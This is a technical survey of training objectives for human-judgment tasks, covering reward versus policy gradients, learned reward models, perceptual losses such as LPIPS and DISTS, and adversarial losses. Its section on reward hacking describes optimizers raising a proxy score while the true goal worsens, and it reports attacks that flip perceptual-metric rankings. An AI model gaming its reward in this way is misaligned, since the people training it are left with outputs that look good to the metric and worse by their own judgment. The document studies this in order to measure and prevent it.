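# Hand-Designed Losses, Reward Gradients and Learned Rewards: How to Choose a Training Objective for Human Judgment

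## Three ways to turn human judgment into a training signal

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, until its outputs score well on a measure called the training objective. For a model that forecasts temperature, the objective is easy to write because it can simply be the error in degrees. It is harder to write for tasks that depend on human judgment. Most people can pick the better of two summaries, or tell a sharp photograph from a smeared one, but almost nobody can write a formula that agrees with their picks. Susano Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, name translation and summarization as notorious cases of this difficulty.

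Researchers have three main ways around this. They can design a differentiable objective by hand and hope that it tracks what people like. They can take a network that scores outputs and backpropagate the gradient of its score through the output into the model. Or they can train a network to predict human verdicts, then train the model to raise that network's score with reinforcement learning, which needs the score but not its gradient. These approaches overlap because each combines a choice of where the objective comes from with a choice of how its signal reaches the model.

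### How a model learns from a score

A loss is an objective that training minimizes, and a reward is the same thing with the sign flipped, so training maximizes it. An objective is differentiable if one can compute its slope with respect to the output, meaning how much the score would change if the output changed slightly. Backpropagation applies the chain rule in reverse, from the score through each operation of the network, to compute the slope with respect to every parameter in a single backward pass. The optimizer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score. This works only if every operation between the parameters and the score has a usable slope.

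A language model breaks the chain of gradients from the reward to the parameters because it chooses text at random from a fixed set of tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, then drawing one. A tiny change in a parameter can make "cat" slightly more probable than "dog", but there is no token between the two, so the text can't change gradually and gradients can't pass through it.

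A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, is trained by adding noise to real images and learning to remove it. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, guided by a text prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 steps. Each step is a smooth calculation, so a small change in the model's parameters produces a small change in the final image.

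### Where the objective comes from

The oldest source of a training signal is a formula that someone writes by hand, such as the average difference between two images' pixels or the number of words a summary shares with a reference. A second source is real examples. A network that has learned to recognize photographs, or to tell real ones from generated ones, can score outputs without anyone having graded one.

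The third source is human judgment itself, and here the usual tool is a reward model, a network that predicts how well people would judge an output. Most reward models learn from comparisons: people look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such picks into scores. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

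P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make people's recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P over all comparisons.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula also ranks all outputs on a single scale. It can represent raters who disagree about A and B, but not majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when raters weigh different qualities. Finally, the comparisons constrain the network's scores only near the outputs that people compared, and its scores for other outputs are extrapolations.

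### How the signal reaches the model

Here x is an output, θ is the model's parameters, p(x; θ) is the probability that the model produces x, and E is an average over the model's random outputs. Training needs the slope of the average reward, d/dθ E[r(x)]. There are too many possible images or texts to average over, so the slope has to be estimated from samples. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues derive the two estimates that matter here in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019).

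The reward gradient moves the output. Suppose the generator first draws its random noise and then turns that noise into x by a fixed calculation. With the noise held still, the chain rule gives

d/dθ E[r(x)] = E[ dr/dx · dx/dθ ]

The first factor is the derivative of the reward with respect to the output, the second is the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters, and both must exist.

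The policy gradient moves the probabilities and leaves the outputs alone. The average reward is the sum of p(x; θ) · r(x) over all outputs, and only p depends on θ. Because the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p,

d/dθ E[r(x)] = E[ r(x) · d/dθ log p(x; θ) ]

The method draws an output, scores it, and makes it more likely in proportion to its score. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible sources for it, including a physical robot, a human-preference model and a fixed rule. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, uses a reward that parses web code, runs yes-or-no checks and calls another language model over the internet for a grade. Gradients can't pass through any of these steps. The formula also uses log-probabilities, which a language model already computes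 for every token.

Subtracting a well-chosen constant b, called a baseline, from the reward removes much of the noise in the estimate without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, which makes the slope of log p average to zero. With the baseline, outputs that score above b become more likely and outputs that score below it become less likely.

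Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, keep the source of feedback and the optimization mechanism apart as two axes of their survey. Common usage often doesn't. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" names one of each, which makes it easy to suppose that human feedback requires reinforcement learning. Set out as a grid, the choices look like this:

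| Source of the objective | Reward gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Pixel-by-pixel image losses | Evaluation scores for object detectors and summaries |
| Learned from real examples | Perceptual losses; discriminators for images | Discriminators for text |
| Learned from human judgments | Direct reward backpropagation in image generators | Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models |

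Engineered losses are in the top two cells of the middle column, with direct reward backpropagation below them. Reward models with reinforcement learning are in the bottom right cell. People also use the methods in the other two cells on the right. Some methods fit neither column, including those that train a model directly on preferred and rejected outputs.

The three categories overlap. Engineered losses can have learned parts: a perceptual loss compares images by the features that a trained network extracts, and the discriminator behind an adversarial loss keeps learning while the generator does. Reward models are neural networks and therefore differentiable, even where reinforcement learning treats them as black boxes. Clark and colleagues objected in 2023 that reinforcement learning used this way "discards useful information". The objection is strong for images but much weaker for text,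 because gradients can't pass through the sampling of tokens, however smooth the reward model is.

Even for images, some researchers choose not to use the reward's gradient when it is available. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) train a fast diffusion model to match the output of a slow one. They score the match with differentiable networks, including the perceptual metric LPIPS, but still train with a policy gradient. One reason is that it needs less memory, because it handles one sampling step at a time, while a reward gradient has to keep or recompute every step it passes through. Another is that they can switch to a reward that isn't differentiable. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rate policy-gradient training as more memory-efficient and reward backpropagation as faster.

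Some methods also move a reward from one column to another. If a reward has no slope, Uehara and colleagues note, one can train a differentiable imitation of it, though this requires more data and adds another source of error. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) does the reverse with an aesthetic score, a network's rating of how attractive an image is. It hides the score's slope and estimates it from the scores of slightly perturbed images. This was somewhat less efficient than training with the exact slope, but still reached a substantially higher reward than a policy-gradient method in the same running time.

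Most of the computation in the reward gradient goes into dx/dθ, which for a diffusion model runs through every denoising step. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing it. The method takes the slope of the reward at the finished image, adds fresh noise to that image, and trains the model to shift its output for the noisy version in the direction of that slope. This assumes that a small change to the noisy image carries through unchanged to the finished one. The assumption isn't exactly true, but the paper proves that, under stated conditions, a small step in the resulting direction still increases the reward.

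### A worked example

A generator with one parameter, θ, shows how far the two estimates can differ. It outputs a number x = θ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise (mean 0, variance 1). The reward is −(x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. The average reward is then −(θ − 3)² − 1, and its slope at θ = 0 is exactly 6.

Both estimates average 6, but their variances differ greatly. The reward gradient from one sample is −2(x − 3) = 6 − 2ε, with variance 4. For the policy gradient, the slope of log p is ε, so one sample gives −(ε − 3)² · ε, with variance 222. Subtracting the mean reward, −10, as a baseline reduces this to 82, and the best constant baseline, −12, reduces it only to 78. Estimating the true gradient of 6 with a standard error of 10% takes about a dozen samples with the reward gradient, about 620 with the plain policy gradient and about 230 with the mean reward as baseline.

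The policy gradient looks better in an example with a single number than it does with many. Suppose there are 1,000 such numbers, each with its own parameter and quadratic reward, and the model receives only the total reward. The reward gradient for each parameter still has variance 4, because the chain rule keeps only the term that the parameter affects. The policy gradient multiplies each parameter's noise by the total, including 999 unrelated terms, so its variance rises to about 38,000 even with the baseline. Mohamed and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the policy gradient's variance grows with the number of terms in the reward, while the reward gradient's variance has a bound that does not depend on dimension. Starting from a good model is part of the practical solution. Susano Pinto and colleagues first train their model to imitate correct outputs, and judge that using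 a policy gradient from scratch would most likely be unworkable on their tasks.

If the reward is instead 1 when x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, raising θ makes a reward of 1 more likely, and the true slope of the expected reward at θ = 0 is 0.242. But the reward's own slope is zero everywhere except at x = 1, where it is undefined, so every sample of the reward gradient is zero and θ never changes. The policy gradient still gives the right answer, because about 84% of its samples earn no reward and contribute zero, the rest contribute their ε, and the average is 0.242. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analyse the same kind of step and point out that the wrong estimate has zero variance. Choosing the estimator with the lower measured variance would therefore mean choosing the wrong one.

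Replacing the step with a steep ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.995 and x = 1.005 makes the reward gradient correct on average, but its variance is high. Only about one sample in 400 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 100. The average over a batch of 100 samples is therefore zero nearly four times in five, and otherwise at least 1, more than four times the true value. The variance per sample is about 24, compared with 0.34 for the policy gradient. The reward gradient had the lower variance with the quadratic reward, so this reversal supports the warning by Mohamed and colleagues that no estimator has the lowest variance in every case.

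It is less clear how often this causes problems in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed that the error at jumps is real. But on standard simulated robots, they got strong results by mixing the two estimates according to their variance at each time step, with no special handling of jumps. The result applies to images and summaries only by analogy, but it suggests that a few jumps in a reward need not rule out using the reward gradient.

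### Reward hacking and three yardsticks

Every objective in the grid is a proxy for a judgment that nobody could write down. Reward hacking means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse by that judgment. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching plans never increases that reward while leaving the house dirtier. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Unhackable proxies are rare. If the robot may also choose among plans at random, with any probabilities, a proxy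 is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

Nearly every proxy is hackable by that standard, so it doesn't help us choose which proxies are worth using. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test based on the model before optimization, called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The definition covers both handwritten and learned objectives. It is lenient, because it would not yet count a case where a model's outputs improved and then lost half of that gain.

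If the proxy is trustworthy near the starting model, one remedy is to stay near it. KL divergence measures the distance. For a trained model q and its starting model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = E[ log q(x) − log p(x) ]

averaged over outputs of q. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as q produces outputs that p would rarely have produced. A common objective, which Uehara and colleagues set out for diffusion models, is the average reward minus α times this divergence. In the worked example, moving the mean from 0 to θ costs a divergence of θ²/2, and with the quadratic reward the best θ is 6 / (2 + α). With no penalty the model goes all the way to 3. With α = 1 it stops at 2, and with α = 4 at 1. If people had only ever judged outputs between −2 and 2, the reward's peak at 3 would be a guess, and the penalty would set how far to trust it.

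Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of this general type guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker. They also argue that χ² divergence, measured between the situations and actions that the two policies encounter, is a better choice than KL divergence. It prevented hacking better in their four realistic test settings, one of which involved a language model.

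We can compare objectives by three criteria. The first is transparency, or how well we can tell what an objective rewards by reading or probing it. We can read a short program line by line, but we have to probe a reward model by altering outputs and watching how the score changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for trained models, makes its main distinction here, between a checker we can trust and a learned reward we have to watch. But a readable objective can still be unsafe. In one of the traffic simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the proxy was simply average vehicle speed, yet optimizing it made commutes longer than they were under ordinary driving.

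Exploitability is how easily an optimizer finds bad outputs that score well. It depends on both the objective and the optimizer. A score computed from a network's features cannot register changes that leave those features the same, and Tighkhorshid and colleagues report that their model drifts in just those directions once the reward stops improving in others. A reward gradient gives the direction that raises the score, even if that direction exploits a flaw in the reward, whereas a policy gradient method has to sample a flawed output before it can reinforce it. Optimizers that use reward gradients should therefore find weaknesses sooner, at least where the reward is smooth.

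Training objectives use human labels, reward queries and compute, which are counted separately because the amounts can differ widely. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used 3,200 scored images and about four hours on one graphics processor, with no new human labels. A reward model may need many thousands of human comparisons before its first query, but each query then takes almost no resources. Having a person grade every output requires no labels in advance but a new label for each output. Reward gradients reduce the number of queries but use more memory for each one. If the judge is a commercial language model that charges by the call, the number of queries can matter more than the number of labels or the amount of compute.

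## Perceptual losses in image restoration

Image restoration turns a damaged image back into a clean one. The damage may be noise, motion blur, heavy compression or low resolution, and repairing low resolution is called super-resolution. Training data is easy to make, because researchers can damage good photographs and train a network to undo the damage. The undamaged photograph, or reference, is available at every training step. Researchers must choose how to measure the distance between the network's output and the reference.

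### Why squared error blurs

The usual distance is squared error: subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. The trouble starts when several different originals could have produced the same damaged image. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). A network that outputs the value a has an expected squared error of

½a² + ½(1 − a)²

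If a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1), the expected squared error is 0.5 if the network outputs either black or white, but only 0.25 if it outputs 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards mid-grey, even though the original pixel was not grey. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability. If a sharp edge could lie in any of five neighbouring positions, the average is a gradual ramp across all five. Averaging many possible patches of grass gives a smooth green area.

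If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, absolute error, which doesn't square the difference, has an expected value of 0.5 for every shade in between, so it neither favours nor discourages grey. Such ambiguity is common in super-resolution, because enlarging an image fourfold in each direction means filling in 16 pixels for every one in the input.

Squared error also penalizes differences that people barely notice, such as a one-pixel shift of the whole image. The standard score in the field, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is squared error on a logarithmic scale with the sign flipped, so a network trained on squared error should do well on PSNR regardless of how its images look. Even a better distance measure cannot remove the conflict between fidelity and realism, which is known as the perception-distortion tradeoff.

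### Comparing features instead of pixels

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, measured distance inside another network. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer network that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each of its layers produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place. If φ(y) stands for the features of the reference at one layer, and φ(ŷ) for those of the output, the feature reconstruction loss is

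‖φ(ŷ) − φ(y)‖² / (C · H · W)

where C is the number of feature maps and H and W are their height and width. VGG-16 stays fixed during training, and the gradient passes through it to the restoration network.

A simple example shows why a loss on features can reduce blur. If two neighbouring pixels were originally either (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, the expected squared pixel error is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), which is uniform grey. The contrast between the pixels, meaning their absolute difference, is 1 in both possible originals but 0 in the grey pair. A loss on contrast is therefore zero for either sharp answer and highest for the grey one. But this loss can't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), which matters if the network could have worked out the right one.

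Johnson and colleagues also used a second loss, from earlier work by Leon Gatys and others, to copy the style of a painting onto a photograph. It compares Gram matrices. The entry for feature maps c and c′ is

G(c, c′) = Σ φ(c) · φ(c′) / (C · H · W)

with the sum running over every position in the image. A large entry means that two features tend to appear together, as yellow and swirling strokes might in a Van Gogh. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving the features around together leaves the matrix unchanged. The style loss is the squared difference between the two images' matrices, so it rewards matching colours and textures wherever they occur. The super-resolution networks used only the feature reconstruction loss.

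The networks trained with a feature loss scored poorly on PSNR. On BSD100, a set of 100 test photographs, the feature-loss network scored 24.95 decibels at fourfold enlargement. An identical network trained with a pixel loss scored 25.91, ordinary interpolation 25.96, and SRCNN, a leading method of the time, 26.90.

Later papers disagree about whether people ever judged these images. The conference version of Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) includes a study with online workers, but the preprint does not. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, write that nobody had tested the results against human judgments, which is true only of the preprint. In the study, five workers compared each pair of images. According to the supplement, a majority preferred the feature-trained network to SRCNN on 96 of the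 100 photographs, by 445 votes to 55 overall. A majority preferred it to the pixel-trained version of the same network on all 100, by 479 votes to 21.

The comparison with the twin isolates the effect of the loss, but the twin was a weak baseline, since it also lost to SRCNN on every photograph. SRCNN was a stronger baseline, but its design and training data also differed. The instructions may have helped the feature loss too, because they described the study to workers as being about "enhancing details in images". Still, a margin of eight to one is hard to explain by wording alone, and the workers' preference went against the PSNR ranking.

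With the feature loss, many outputs had a fine grid pattern, which grew worse when the loss used later layers of VGG-16. The loss also worked better on some subjects than others. In one enlarged photograph, the network sharpened a horse and its rider but left the trees behind them soft. In the style-transfer experiments, a cat's face stayed clear while its body did not. Johnson and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has features selective for people and animals because its training photographs contained them. The formula for the loss fits on one line, but which images score well depends on millions of weights that nobody chose for this purpose, so the loss is less transparent than its formula suggests.

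### Calibrating features with human judgments

The LPIPS metric adds human judgments to this method. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, each taking roughly three seconds. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, and the outputs of neural networks and of real restoration software.

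LPIPS computes the distance between two patches in four steps:

1. Pass both patches through a trained classifier and take the features at several layers.
2. At each position, scale the features to unit length.
3. Subtract one patch's features from the other's, multiply each channel by its own weight, and square.
4. Average over positions, then add up the channels and layers.

The channel weights are learned from human judgments. A small network takes the distances for the two distorted copies and predicts which copy people chose. Training adjusts the channel weights to improve that prediction and keeps the classifier fixed. With a VGG classifier, there are only 1,472 channel weights to learn. The procedure resembles fitting a reward model to comparisons, except that nearly all of the model exists before people make any comparisons.

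Training on human answers added little. Without calibration, features from three classifiers agreed with people's answers 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for squared error and 63.1% for SSIM, an older handwritten measure of local structure. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, which left limited room for improvement. On images from real restoration software, calibration raised the three classifiers' agreement by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole classifier on the human answers worked better on the artificial distortions, but on the real software it agreed with people less often than the untouched features did, apparently because the additional adjustable weights were fitted to the kinds of damage in the training set.

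### Rebuilding a known image

A measure can agree with people about existing images and still be a poor objective to optimize. Ding and colleagues tested 17 quality measures by starting from one image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to reduce the measured distance to a reference image. One run started from pure noise and another from a JPEG-compressed copy of the reference. The test involves no network and no ambiguity, because the optimizer can set every pixel freely and could always reproduce the reference exactly.

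The score improved greatly for every measure, but many of the final images looked worse than the starting image, often with artifacts specific to the measure.

Whether a measure recovers the reference depends on what information it discards. An injective mapping gives different images different representations, so only the reference itself has zero distance to the reference. Measures of this kind, including the multi-scale version of SSIM (MS-SSIM) and a newer feature-based one called DISTS, recovered the reference. The other mappings, which Ding and colleagues call surjective, send many images to the same representation. The contrast feature from the toy example does this, because the pixel pairs (0.1, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9) have the same contrast but different brightness. If the reference is the first pair and the optimizer arrives at the second, the loss is zero and no gradient corrects the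 brightness.

Sometimes a measure's flaw is visible in its formula. GMSD compares local gradients and then takes the standard deviation of the results across the image. If every region is wrong by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and the score is perfect. The information a deep network discards is harder to describe, and an optimizer can add distortions without penalty on its way to a good score. One of the failed measures, the network GTI-CNN, had been trained to ignore small geometric changes, but it discarded too much other information as well. Starting from the JPEG copy generally gave better results than starting from noise, because the copy's brightness was already roughly right.

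The test needs no human labels, so it is an easy way to check any differentiable objective that has a known right answer. But passing it isn't enough, because squared error passes trivially and still produces blurry images when a network is trained on it. The test shows whether the right image gets the best possible score, but it is weak evidence of how well a measure ranks imperfect images, which are usually all that a restoration network can produce.

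### Eleven measures as training losses

Ding and colleagues then chose eleven measures and trained a separate network for each measure on each of four tasks: denoising, deblurring, fourfold super-resolution and compression. They trained all 44 networks first on mean absolute error (MAE) and then on the assigned measure, which took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. To check that the optimization had worked, they scored every network with every measure. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a measure also scored best on it, so failed optimization could not explain poor images.

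In the human study, 25 people aged 18 to 22 saw the outputs of two networks on either side of the reference and picked the better one. The study compared every pair of measures on 20 photographs in each of four tasks. This made 4,400 comparisons, each judged by at least five people. Ding and colleagues converted the votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model.

The table below gives two measures of agreement with people. The first is rank correlation with human ratings in TID2013, a standard collection of artificially damaged images. The second is agreement with people's votes on images from the trained networks, averaged over the four tasks; guessing would give 50%.

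| Measure | What it compares | TID2013 correlation | Agreement on trained networks' images | Typical fault when optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixels | not given | not given | Blur |
| MS-SSIM | Local structure at several scales | 0.82 | 63% | Blur |
| VIF | Information preserved from the reference | 0.65 | 60% | Exaggerated contrast |
| CW-SSIM | Wavelet patterns, allowing small shifts | 0.73 | 59% | Blur, repeating patterns |
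| MAD | Visible errors and local statistics | 0.74 | 66% | White dots |
| FSIM | Edges and local phase | 0.85 | 53% | Ripples along edges |
| GMSD | Gradients only | 0.82 | 48% | Ripples, darkening |
| VSI | Gradients, colour and salient regions | 0.89 | 51% | Ripples along edges |
| NLPD | Local contrast, modelled on early vision | 0.81 | 60% | Blur |
| LPIPS | Calibrated VGG features | 0.67 | 76% | Leftover noise |
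| DISTS | Structure and texture of VGG features | 0.83 | 73% | Leftover noise |

VSI had the highest correlation on TID2013, but its agreement with people was close to chance on the images that optimization produced. LPIPS agreed with people best on those images, despite having one of the lowest correlations on TID2013. Part of this reversal is built into the comparison, because each measure ranks the images trained on it first. That also makes the second column informative, since agreement is high only if people like the images that the measure ranks first.

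The best measure to train on depended on the task. In denoising, people ranked the networks trained on MS-SSIM and MAE highest. In the other three tasks, they preferred those trained on DISTS and LPIPS, which were statistically tied except in super-resolution, where DISTS was better. Across those three tasks, the rank correlation between human rankings of the eleven networks and those produced by LPIPS and DISTS was between 0.78 and 0.89, while no other measure exceeded 0.60. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. Denoising requires separating signal from noise, so it helps to train on a measure that gives smooth images better scores. LPIPS and DISTS sometimes scored leftover noise as if it were fine texture. The other tasks require restoring detail that the damage destroyed, so training on a measure that rewards smoothness produces blur.

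As a training loss, MS-SSIM was never significantly better than MAE, although it is far better at predicting human ratings. Many of the more elaborate measures did worse than MAE. Every network had first been trained with MAE, so switching to those measures produced images that people judged worse than those from continued MAE training. This comes close to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the match isn't exact because the measures' correlations with human ratings come from TID2013, not from the starting networks' own images.

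The ripples appear because FSIM, GMSD and VSI depend heavily on the strength of local gradients. A network can score well by adding ripples that reproduce the gradient statistics of the reference. A reader could have predicted some of this from the formulas, but the recovery test and the trained networks show it directly.

VMAF, a video quality measure developed by Netflix, combines several features using a separately trained regression. It is not differentiable, so Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019), in *ProxIQA*, trained a small network to imitate it and backpropagated through that network to train an image compressor. A fixed imitation would have been unreliable, because compressors produce distortions unlike those in existing image collections. After each compressor update, they therefore updated the imitation once on the compressor's newest images. At equal VMAF, the files were up to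 31% smaller than those from a compressor trained on squared error. Because VMAF was also the training target, this result shows that the imitation worked but not how much improvement people would notice.

### Attacks that people cannot see

Small changes to an image can also reverse the rankings of feature-based measures, a weakness the recovery test doesn't reveal. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 comparisons from the LPIPS data on which all the human judges had agreed. They altered the copy that the metric rated closer to the original, to try to reverse the metric's ranking without visibly changing the image. One attack followed the metric's gradient in up to 30 small steps and could change each pixel by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels. Among the comparisons where the metric had originally agreed with people, this attack reversed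 78% for the AlexNet version of LPIPS, 88% for the VGG version, 54% for SSIM, 24% for squared error and 21% for DISTS.

LPIPS can also be fooled without access to its gradient. A second attack used only the metric's scores to find a single pixel to change, and it reversed 82% of the rankings by the AlexNet version and 67% of those by DISTS, which had resisted the gradient attack well. In one test, images designed to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed 43% of the rankings by the VGG version and 33% of those by DISTS. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible but did not run a new human study.

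Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, responded with adversarial training, which solved only part of the problem. At each step they searched for the small change to a distorted patch that most damaged the prediction of people's choice, and trained the metric to predict correctly despite that change. On super-resolution images, an attack lowered agreement with people from 71.4% to 58.9% for ordinary LPIPS and from 71.8% to 63.3% for R-LPIPS. On colourized images, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under the same attack, at 58.0% against 58.7%. Adversarial training also reduced agreement without an attack on traditional distortions such as blur and noise, from 74.6% to 70.9%.

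These attacks matter less for training than one would expect from the percentages, partly because an attacker can search for a separate change to each image, while a restoration network must use one set of parameters for all images. The attacks also expose the opposite error from the one that spoils a trained network's output. They change the score greatly without visibly changing the image, whereas the ripples and dots in Ding's networks are large visible changes that the score does not penalize. Both errors show that distance in feature space is only loosely tied to visible difference, but adversarial training against tiny changes does not directly address the second.

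### Perceptual losses in 2025 and 2026

In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) compared features from four layers of each of 14 pretrained networks, both as similarity metrics and as losses for super-resolution, image segmentation and autoencoding. Plain VGG networks from 2014 did best. Better accuracy on ImageNet did not make a network more useful as a loss, and the choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network.

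Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, found a more surprising mismatch between how well a measure predicts human ratings and how well it works as a loss. They built DISTS-style measures from different networks and used each to train the same super-resolution model. The measure built from a VGG network with random weights came last at predicting human ratings on every benchmark. As a loss, it led to an average quality score of 58.0, close to the 59.4 of trained VGG and well above ResNet-50 at 54.4 and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, at 42.0. Training on absolute pixel error alone gave 52.0. The DISTS-style measures were all injective by design, which may be why random features could still lead the model towards the reference. However, the scores came from four automatic quality models, and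 such models can disagree with people on optimized images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the standard training objective as a weighted sum of pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. When they added an adversarial loss to the perceptual one, the choice of features hardly mattered, and the models trained with the five pretrained networks finished within half a point of each other.

The same combination trains the autoencoders inside many image generators. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller code and reconstructs the image from it, and the generator learns to produce codes. The reconstruction is a form of restoration, with the original image as the reference. VQGAN, an influential autoencoder from 2021, used all three kinds of loss. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of this design: whatever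 the autoencoder loses limits the generator, especially in faces and written text. Some recent generators therefore work directly on pixels, and perceptual losses are used to train these too. PixelGen (2026) adds LPIPS and a loss on features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, to the usual pixel loss.

Agarwal and colleagues compared such losses in a generator with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 100 million captioned images. The generator predicts a clean image from a noisy one, so each prediction has a reference. They tested LPIPS, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 (a network trained on images and text) and their own encoder, LILIE. LILIE is invertible, so the original image can be recovered exactly from its output. They trained it so that a vision-language model could still caption the image correctly from a noise-corrupted version of that output. The scores below measure the distance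 between the generated images as a group and real ones in DINOv2's feature space, and lower is better.

| Loss | Used alone | Added to the pixel loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 66.8 | – |
| LPIPS | 158.5 | 48.7 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124 | 47.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161 | 52.6 |
| LILIE | 55.8 | 53.0 |

The three established feature losses failed on their own but helped when combined with a pixel loss. The recovery test gives reason to expect this, since the pixel term penalizes errors that the features miss. LILIE, which is invertible and so discards no information, worked alone. The comparison doesn't prove that invertibility was the reason, because LILIE also differs from the others in design and training. When added to a pixel loss, LPIPS, from 2018, did better than LILIE and required no new encoder. Training LILIE took about 40 hours on 32 of Google's AI chips.

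The measurements also show that judging a loss with the features it optimizes can be misleading. The generator trained on DINOv2 alone had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.987, where precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in DINOv2's feature space. But its images were degenerate, and its recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, was zero. DINOv2's small lead over LPIPS as an addition to the pixel loss may also be partly due to the choice of feature space.

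Longer training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. With twice as many steps, the pixel loss alone reached 49.2, about what it had reached with LPIPS in half as many steps. The four combinations reached between 38.3 and 40.3. For this generator, adding a perceptual loss helped about as much as doubling the training steps, not counting the extra computation needed to run the loss network at each step.

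## Adversarial losses in images and in text

An adversarial loss needs only a collection of real examples, whereas a perceptual loss needs an undamaged original to compare with each output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the real examples from the generator's outputs, and its score becomes the generator's training signal. Ian Goodfellow and others introduced the method in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It spread quickly through image generation and restoration but never replaced ordinary training for text.

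### The two-player objective

The discriminator D takes an image or a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input is real. The generator G and the discriminator push the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(real)] + E[log(1 − D(generated))]

Training repeats three steps:

1. Produce a batch of outputs with the current generator and draw a batch of real examples.
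2. Adjust D to raise its scores for the real examples and lower them for the outputs.
3. Hold D still and adjust G to raise D's scores for the outputs. For images, this is an ordinary reward gradient that passes through D and the image into G.

In the third step, researchers usually minimize −log D(generated) instead of log(1 − D(generated)). Minimizing either one pushes the score up, but the first gives a stronger signal while the generator is still poor. A discriminator computes a raw score and then squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. If an output gets D = 0.01, the slope with respect to the raw score has size 0.99 under the first formula and 0.01 under the second.

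With the generator held fixed, we can work out the best possible discriminator. Let p(x) be the probability of x among real examples and q(x) its probability among outputs. At each x the discriminator maximizes p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

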